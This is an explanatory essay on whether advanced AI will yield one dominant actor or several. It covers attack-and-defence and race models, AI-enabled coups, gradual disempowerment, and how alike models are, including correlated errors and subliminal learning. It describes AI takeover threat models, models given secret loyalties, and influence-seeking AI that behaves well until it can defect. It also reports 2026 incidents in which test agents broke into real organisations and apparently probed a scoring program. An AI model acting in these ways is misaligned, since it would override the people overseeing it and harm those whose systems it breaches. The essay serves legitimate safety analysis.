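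States can also stop a company from pulling ahead by breaking it up, taking it over, cutting off its chips or forcing it to share its technology. Hanson observed in 2008 that most people would regard a project to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war if they thought it might succeed. Rival states that saw it that way might sabotage the project or attack its data centres.

Such measures depend on governments seeing the danger in time. A government that nationalises its leading laboratory removes a private rival to its own power, but may become a much more dangerous rival to other governments. Other states could form a coalition against it, but Kokotajlo expected a coalition to have more trouble pooling AI research than restricting trade, because research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. This argument is weaker if AI does most of the research, because a coalition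 could then pool its chips.

### Leads among AI developers in 2026

Public scores from 2026 show little sign of one company pulling away. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 within six weeks. On Epoch's broader index, the best score rises by about 15 points a year, so a three-month lead equals only about 4 points. The best score was still on trend in September, and it should eventually rise above the trend if one company is rapidly outpacing the others.

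Those scores describe released models, and the gap between models inside the laboratories could be quite different. METR's data on Anthropic included three models that the company hadn't released. Suppose one company uses each new model for four months before releasing it, and another releases its models at once. If their latest public models are equally capable, the first company is four months ahead. Its models would be about 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If both companies wait equally long, the public scores show the correct lead in time, but not the companies' current capability.

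METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the best evidence that a large gap could open. A company that starts level with its rivals and improves twice as fast would be ahead by a year of their progress after one year. But the speed-up looked smaller when measured against rivals' models, and Anthropic may only have been catching up. If its rivals have also sped up, its lead in time need not grow, although each month of lead would represent more progress.

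The causes of the speed-up fit the conditions under which Kokotajlo's argument still holds. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, and the company has kept the details secret. But Anthropic also sells many of its models, and rivals have their own capable models, so everyone gets some of the benefit of AI assistance.

A company's share of the world's chips isn't enough to determine how large its advantage is, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. A company with a tenth of the chips could run more AI researchers than one with a fifth if it used far fewer of them to serve customers. A country's total is more informative, because in an emergency its government could order companies to move chips from serving customers to research.

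### A model of attack and defence

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, being more capable isn't enough to make the leader dominant. It has to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. The simplest model has two AIs and depends on three lengths of time: how far the second AI is behind the first (the lag), how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and how long it needs to prepare a defence. There is a single winner if:

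attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the second AI is 51 days behind. The second AI is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If both AIs had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the second AI would be ready after 126. Both would survive. Limiting resources helps the defender here because it adds 50 days to the attack but only 25 to the defence, while the lag stays the same.

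The models include a fourth length of time, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call takeoff. It runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting freely and able to plan an attack or defence. They assume this stage takes both AIs equally long, so it cancels out, and they conclude that the length of takeoff doesn't affect polarity. Their takeoff is only an early part of what Bostrom means by the word, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict his. It also requires the attack time to stay the same however long takeoff lasts. If a rapid takeoff made the first AI far more capable before it acted, its attack would take less time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the result would fail if attacks succeeded only with some probability.

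Nobody knows the three times, so the models are mainly useful for turning beliefs about them into probabilities. One actor is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orderings of the three times. In one example, a person who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, gives those four orderings a total probability of 92%. The probability of a single winner is at least that high, because the attacker can also win in the other two orderings if the lag and defence time together are long enough.

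The chance of a single winner can change sharply with the lag. In another example, the average lag is 15 days, the average attack takes 30 days and the average defence takes 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days respectively. The chance is about 0.3%. If the average lag were 30 days and nothing else changed, it would be about 75%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to be faster than defences, based on cybersecurity research. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found a flaw the defender hasn't repaired. If each side finds 99, the chance is still 99%, because the attacker will probably have found the one flaw the defender missed. The defender is safe only when it has found them all. Enough investment may make that possible,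 so better AI could eventually favour defence. Developers could also give their AIs a head start by repairing flaws before anyone attacks.

In the next version of the models, an AI attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation made failure worth −100, the AI would need a chance above 80%. But if a failed attack were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the other AI will nearly always defend itself, because its worst outcome is permanent defeat.

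They also let the second AI attack. Its attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the first AI's defence time, and the second AI risks defeat while it prepares, so it will usually prefer to defend. If neither AI knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend, since either might be about to come under attack.

More competitors make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an independent 92% chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be 66%. The chances might not be independent, because a flaw shared by several rivals could let the leader defeat them together.

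These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the AIs seek power and can't make peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that each AI has reason to mislead the other about its strength, and that the leader can't credibly promise not to attack later. If the weaker AI gave up resources for peace, it would become easier to defeat. They acknowledge that large gains from trade could give the leader a reason to keep such a promise.

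The models also assume that a successful attack disables its target permanently and that a completed defence works against every later attack. These assumptions could be realistic if each AI ran in one place and relied on one set of software. They are less realistic if an AI has copies in many data centres and its owners could restore it from a backup, or if the leader might learn to break a defence a month later. The models also give people no way to intervene once the AIs are free. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't recommend using the models for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war than a race to exploit flaws in software.

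## Is a world with one dominant actor safer than a world with several?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one, so they studied how a single winner might emerge. Other researchers worry more about several developers competing to be first. These positions are compatible because the competition would come before a takeoff and the world with one or several powerful AIs would come after it. If three companies race until one dominates, people face the dangers of the race and then those of a single power.

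### The case for a single leader

A developer that is two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months examining a model that behaves strangely. If it is only two weeks ahead, it would lose its lead by waiting that long, so it may release the model even if most of its staff would rather wait.

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton, an actor with no rivals, was that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. For example, two states may both want to stop building autonomous weapons, but each fears that the other will carry on in secret. A singleton wouldn't have that fear. It could also ban research on engineered viruses in every country.

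### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

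A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

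s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses total safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from skipping precautions, while the benefit of skipping them stays the same.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead determines how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking then has an expected value of about s − Δ for the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses the highest safety level within that limit. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a 70% risk of disaster, and only a leader that is at least 1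 ahead can take every precaution.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and sets s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
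| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about each team's progress all raise the risk here. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. This complicates proposals for companies to publish their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity.

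Adding competitors doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", going from two teams to five cuts that risk from 2.1% to 0.5% if each team knows only its own capability, enmity between teams (e) is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 6 (µ = 6). Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

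The model supports merging teams before the race ends, but it is much less informative about what should follow. One team always wins, so the model compares different numbers of competitors for a single prize and leaves out a world in which several powers last. It also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so a team without rivals would take no risk. But if nobody knew how to align a powerful AI, even a patient monopolist could cause a disaster.

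### How much time could coordination buy?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of the race instead of the level of precaution. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best experts in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of computing power each can spend on research so as to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

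The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to go that fast. The model therefore assumes that companies will race, and estimates how much they might gain by agreeing not to. The gain depends on safety research reducing the danger at a steady rate throughout the extra four years. If safety researchers ran out of useful things to try on weaker models, much of the delay would achieve little.

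Three laboratories under a common rule would have much the same reason to slow down as a single owner of all three. A rule could therefore produce the caution that makes a single leader attractive while keeping three independent developers. But it has to bind every laboratory, because when one slows down alone in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

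### One actor without rivals

A dominant actor has no competitor rushing it, but also none that could stop it. If the actor is a misaligned AI, no other AI of similar ability can expose its deception, defend computer networks against it or help people regain control. If the actor is a company or government with obedient AI, the danger comes from the people in charge.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Past coups needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. A coup could fail if enough of them refused, but AI could do their work without refusing.

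A head of government might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when those orders break the law. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it served its users normally until that person wanted it to act. An army that installed the model might not discover the loyalty in time, and the model could pass it on to successors it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into military systems and design weapons while its opponents had nothing comparable.

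Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest capabilities. A court or parliament with AI as good as the president's would more easily notice a plot. These checks matter even in a country that dominates the world, because anyone who seized its government would gain everything it controlled. In a world of several powers, a coup in one country would leave the others able to resist, although the new regime might later defeat them.

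A group that hands an army to AI in order to take power also makes it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Work to prevent human coups therefore partly overlaps with work to prevent AI takeovers.

The last danger is that one actor's rule could become permanent. Dictators grow old and their deputies plot against them, but an AI that enforced a ruler's wishes wouldn't age, and its copies could keep the same goals for centuries. With no foreign powers left, pressure for change would have to come from inside a society the AI policed. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750, and a government that gained permanent control then might have kept it legal while believing it was protecting a just order.

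### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin their case for a world with several powerful actors with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act on humanity's behalf. People might also influence the rest by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

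Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many of them humanity needs on its side. If each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the aligned share of a very large population will almost certainly be close to 10%. Humanity is then almost certainly safe if it needs only 5% of the AIs to be aligned. If it needs 20%, it almost certainly isn't safe, and it would have been better off with a single AI, which would at least have had a 10% chance of being aligned.

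Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs could also kill bystanders, and that a high enough risk of such wars would make a single winner safer. The risk from a single winner comes mostly at the start, while the risk of war recurs every year. If several powers had a 1% chance each year of a war that destroyed humanity, the total risk would pass 40% after 51 years. To avoid this, they would need to make peace very reliable, or eventually replace their rivalry with something more stable.

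War could also break out before any AI is superhuman, because a state that expects its rival to become invincible soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

### Do rivals have to race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous shared danger wouldn't stop a race. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, each competitor expects the same harm from it whether they race or hold back. That harm therefore doesn't affect their decision, which leaves only the fear of coming second to influence it.

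This holds only if racing leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If a government expects a 20% risk whether it races or not, it may as well try to win. But if racing would raise the risk to 30%, the extra 10 percentage points are a reason to hold back, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger that reason is.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing increases the danger and makes the opponent more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than governments think. If so, a government could be better off holding back even if it cared only about its own citizens. But its leaders would have to believe this, and believe that their rivals did too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make those beliefs harder to reach, because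 it encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation on safety between the United States and China.

### How people could lose influence slowly

Competition could also harm people without a war or a sudden takeover. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes AI that becomes very good at whatever people can measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might succeed at first by preventing crime and later by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. People could correct the measures for a while, but the systems would eventually become too complicated to understand. A country that stopped using such AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

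The second part of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well in training and at work because that is how it gains responsibility. It might stop cooperating during a war or a large cyberattack, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thought a faster takeoff made this more likely to happen inside one laboratory rather than across society.

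Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out even though no single person or AI is responsible. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need anything from people. Competition rewards the companies that produce the most, and these companies gradually use up resources that people need to survive.

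Christiano objected that an aligned company could be just as automated and efficient and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. If every company's AI served its owners faithfully, it isn't obvious why competition would leave those owners powerless.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's influence depends on institutions needing them, and that aligned AI could remove that need. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Voting and boycotts also matter, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than either to keep institutions serving people.

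They compare the likely result to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments can give less attention to their citizens. If taxes on AI companies paid for the government and AI did its policing, officials would lose little by ignoring voters. Citizens could demand a share of the new wealth, but they would then rely on payments from a government that no longer needed them.

Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI could create and spread ideas by itself, a harmful ideology might survive without human believers.

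Living standards might rise for much of this process, making it hard to recognise, and every AI might do exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent the loss of human influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because workers who lost their incomes would still be able to vote and disrupt the economy for some years, and might stop the process. The argument for these scenarios is stronger if change is so gradual that no single year provokes a revolt.

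One dominant actor would remove the competitive pressure in these accounts. It could keep people in important jobs even if AI were cheaper, because no rival would profit from its inefficiency. But it wouldn't restore the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A world government with AI workers and AI police would need its citizens even less than a national government with enemies would.

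### Deterrence, joint development and common rules

Some proposals try to prevent both a reckless race and a single victor. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive attempt, others could sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its project to fail.

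The main objection to deterrence is that rivals have to know when to act. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a laboratory could triple the efficiency of its software without visibly changing its buildings. A state might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over a harmless project. A rapid takeoff would make both mistakes more likely, since governments would have only weeks to judge the evidence. Deterrence also does not prevent the slow loss of human influence, which could happen in every country at once.

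Joint development would bring the leading states into one project, usually modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that more than twenty states fund together. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger reduces the number of teams, and shared ownership gives members less reason to fear the winner. A project with no serious rival could also spend years on safety.

But such a project would concentrate power in the institution that ran it. A secret loyalty in its AI could affect every member, and there might be no independent project of similar strength to discover it. Members could require several governments to approve each important use of the AI. This would make it harder for anyone to seize power, but a single member might then block an urgent repair. States would also have to trust one another not to take the project's discoveries home and continue alone.

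Gan's common rule would keep the developers separate and limit only how fast they go. Its weakness is enforcement, since each company would gain by cheating. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race.

In his model, laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies would probably keep some discoveries secret. Complete openness would also give dangerous methods to anyone with enough chips, which might be worse than a race between three companies.

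### How many actors have to behave well?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one good actor can protect everyone or one bad actor can harm everyone. The table compares the chance of a safe outcome with one AI and with five, assuming that each AI has the same independent chance of being aligned. For the five AIs, it shows results under three assumptions about how many must be aligned.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Five AIs, one is enough | Five AIs, three needed | Five AIs, all needed |
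|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

If the main danger is deception, one aligned AI among the five may be enough to protect people, because it can warn them about the others. If the AIs fought over resources, a majority might have to be aligned. If any of them could release a virus that nobody could stop, all five would have to be aligned, and a single AI would be safer even if each had a 90% chance of being aligned. The comparison also changes if those chances aren't independent. If one flawed training method produced all five, they might all be misaligned, and five would protect people no better than one.

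The dangers that matter most depend on whether developers have solved alignment. If they haven't, a race is especially harmful because it takes away time they need to solve it. A single cautious project would then have an advantage, as long as it waited until its AI was ready to deploy. If they have solved alignment, racing to build a safe system is much less harmful, but a dominant AI will do whatever its owners want. The main reason to prefer several powers is then to prevent a coup or permanent rule by one group, though those powers would still have to avoid war and keep their citizens from losing influence.

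## How alike will advanced AI systems and their developers be?

Five AIs protect people better than one only if they are unlikely to fail together. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be either all about equally aligned or all about equally misaligned, which would make them likely to fail together.

### Five reasons to expect similar systems

Hubinger's first reason is that training an advanced AI takes far more computation than running it. A developer that can afford the training can also afford to run many copies. If an insurer and a law firm want different services, the developer will fine-tune one model for both instead of training two from scratch.

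His second reason is that most organisations will find it much cheaper to license the first advanced AI than to train a competitor. Some will train their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI. His third reason is that these organisations will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would waste a huge amount of money.

The fourth concerns later generations. People will use the first advanced AI to help build the next one. If the first is reasonably good at alignment research, Hubinger expects its successor to have similar alignment, especially if developers build it by fine-tuning the first.

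Finally, he accepts that smaller and more reckless groups will eventually be able to afford training. But he expects the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that these groups' systems would be too weak by comparison to threaten humanity's survival.

Most organisations now license AI, as Hubinger predicted. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies have each trained their own leading models. One commenter on his proposal argued that somebody will always repeat an expensive training run once it has worked. Systems from separate training runs can still be alike if the companies use the same methods, so the case for homogeneity now depends more on companies copying each other's methods than on organisations licensing the same models.

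The argument about latecomers is weaker because a system that could help a small group make an unstoppable virus would be dangerous even if much better AIs existed.

### Alike in what respect?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Hubinger treated homogeneity as a single quantity instead of saying what the systems would have in common. He accepted that cheap copying, licensing and imitation would lead to similar algorithms, but not that they would lead to similar fine-tuning data, which he expected to significantly affect alignment.

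Shah still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, because he thought people would work to align all of them. On his view, the similarity could disappear wherever people neglected that work. Hubinger instead attributed the similarity to the way developers build AI, which could lead systems to share a misalignment as easily as good alignment.

Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters less once a general model can do every task its users need, because fine-tuning it for one job then mostly selects which task it does. Suppose a model can already draft contracts and diagnose engine faults, but its real aim is to get high scores from whoever checks its work. If a garage fine-tuned it to diagnose faults, by Hubinger's argument it would still aim for high scores.

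Shah asked whether this applied to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Hubinger said his argument was about systems that pursue a fairly coherent goal of their own, and that he was quite uncertain here. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training gives a model one stable goal or a collection of habits that further training can change. Another commenter expected the learning algorithms to be similar but the trained models to differ, because fine-tuning could more or less turn one model into another.

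Even if several systems were misaligned, they might not share the same wrong goal. Hubinger thought they probably would, because the same training process tends to favour the same simple substitute for what developers want. A different commenter expected misalignment to produce random goals.

Some indirect evidence supports Hubinger's view. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that once neural networks pass a certain size, making them larger reduces how much their predictions depend on the particular sample of training data. However, this finding concerns only predictions, and two systems that give the same answers to nearly every test question could still have different goals.

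The least disputed similarity is the design of the networks. Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. One commenter compared this to fighter planes, nearly all of which were cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal-skinned monoplanes in the Second. Another replied that vehicles as a whole are extremely varied. AIs that compete to do the same job may therefore have similar designs, while a chatbot and a program that predicts protein shapes have little in common.

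### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so researchers compare their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

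Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the network's design might not be enough to make models more diverse.

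This is some evidence against Shah's expectation that fine-tuning would make systems differ. But these developers were all fine-tuning general assistants for much the same purpose, so the result doesn't show what happens when organisations fine-tune one model for very different work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

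Sharing a developer explained little of this. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, it raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while a standard increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a basic architecture about 8. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them. If the two have a common origin, counting brand names would overstate the number of different models in use.

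Random guessing is a low baseline, though. If a question has one tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, many people would choose the tempting one too. The answer key may also be wrong, so two models that were both right would seem to share a mistake. As models improve, such questions could make up more of their remaining errors, which might explain part of the trend. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on what one expects of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

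Several papers from 2026 measure how strongly models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers forecasts of 568 events, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* covers rough estimates of quantities. *Hidden Clones* tests models that answer questions about images, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* compares leading models on 62 tasks.

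| Task | Models | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 on average |
| Estimates of quantities | 15 small models | 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases count for less |
| Questions about images | 17 models | 0.67 in the same family, 0.53 in different families |
| 62 tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |
| The same 62 tasks | A group of other leading models | 0.90 on average |

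Most of these correlations are high. *Hidden Clones* calculates that asking all 17 models is worth about as much as asking three independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. If many of the 568 events were surprising, even careful people would have been wrong in the same direction.

The main contrary result is that Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74 on the forecasts but only 0.12 on the 62 tasks. Different model versions may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that two systems can share most of their mistakes on one kind of work and few on another. Evidence from forecasts or exam questions therefore can't establish how similarly two models would behave given a chance to deceive their operators.

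Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably produce diversity. On questions about images, models in the same family made more similar errors than models from different families, but there was no detectable difference on estimates of quantities. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. That comparison involved very few models, but it suggests that using one company's AI to check another's may miss errors they share.

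### Do they have the same ideas?

Most of these tests have correct answers, but in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a slogan or describing a product. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which answered every request 50 times. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

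Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with scores of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request will score far higher than that even if they contain different ideas. One model might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both answers would be short metaphors about time. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 in the original data.

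Some similarity remained after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while pairs of answers to the same request in the original paper scored that high two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI label what each answer compared time to. The label was a river for 81% of answers from 15 recent models and 90% of answers from 43 of the models in the original paper.

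People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may simply reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original work included no human answers for comparison, and they leave open whether the models are unusually alike. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

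Some of the similarity depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were too hard to classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A company could therefore make its assistant sound less like its rivals' with a few lines of instructions, but the result is only weak evidence that instructions could change the underlying model's reasoning.

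Overlapping training data may explain these results. Developers all train on much of the same public writing, and some may also train on text from other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible causes, but they couldn't test either because companies keep their training data secret.

### Do AIs pass on their traits?

Hubinger's argument about successors has some experimental support. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes names cats when asked about its favourite animal.

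In the original experiments, this worked only if the teacher and student shared a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same base model can learn to predict those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, and in that model the direction also corresponds to a love of cats.

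A different model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers shouldn't have the same effect on it. Blank and colleagues checked part of this by finding the directions for ten traits in a Qwen model and in OLMo, an open model from another developer. A model's direction for a trait reliably helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait only when the teacher was the same model. OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

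Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it with full fine-tuning too, though mostly in very small models. Student models also don't inherit traits exactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), they often gained more of a related trait than of the teacher's own.

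A model can also influence a successor by grading it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model passed its traits to a student model only through the scores it gave during training. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If developers let their current AI grade its successor, it may reward the successor for sharing its own blind spots.

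These experiments support Hubinger's claim more strongly for models from the same company than for models from different companies. A developer that builds each model from the last could pass on a hidden misalignment even after removing every visible sign of it from the training data. A rival with a different base model would probably avoid this transfer, although it could still copy traits visible in the text. But most of these experiments test simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and nobody knows whether a complicated goal would survive many generations of models.

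### How alike are the developers?

Developers can also be alike in their incentives, staff, methods and safety practices. The leading companies compete for the same customers, recruit from one another and build on the same published research. Their safety practices became more alike in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted embedded evaluators and the White House Accord. A gap in their shared practices could lead to the same failure at several companies.

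Something like that may have happened during security tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in one test broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The models made a similar kind of error even though rival companies had trained them separately. One possible cause is that both companies reward agents for completing difficult tasks, which could teach an agent to keep going when it should stop.

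Faulty tests are another possible cause, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. If developers tell an agent to attack a practice network but accidentally leave that network connected to the internet, the agent might enter a real company's computers, mistaking them for part of the exercise. If two companies hired the same contractor to build their tests, a single mistake by the contractor could cause incidents at both. The companies would then be alike in how they test their models, and the incidents would be much weaker evidence that the models have similar goals.

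A faulty setting explains less of the OpenAI case. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A gap in the test's security could have let them break out, but it wouldn't have made them try to learn about the scoring program. The clearest similarity between the two companies is that both ran agents capable of hacking without reliably confining them.

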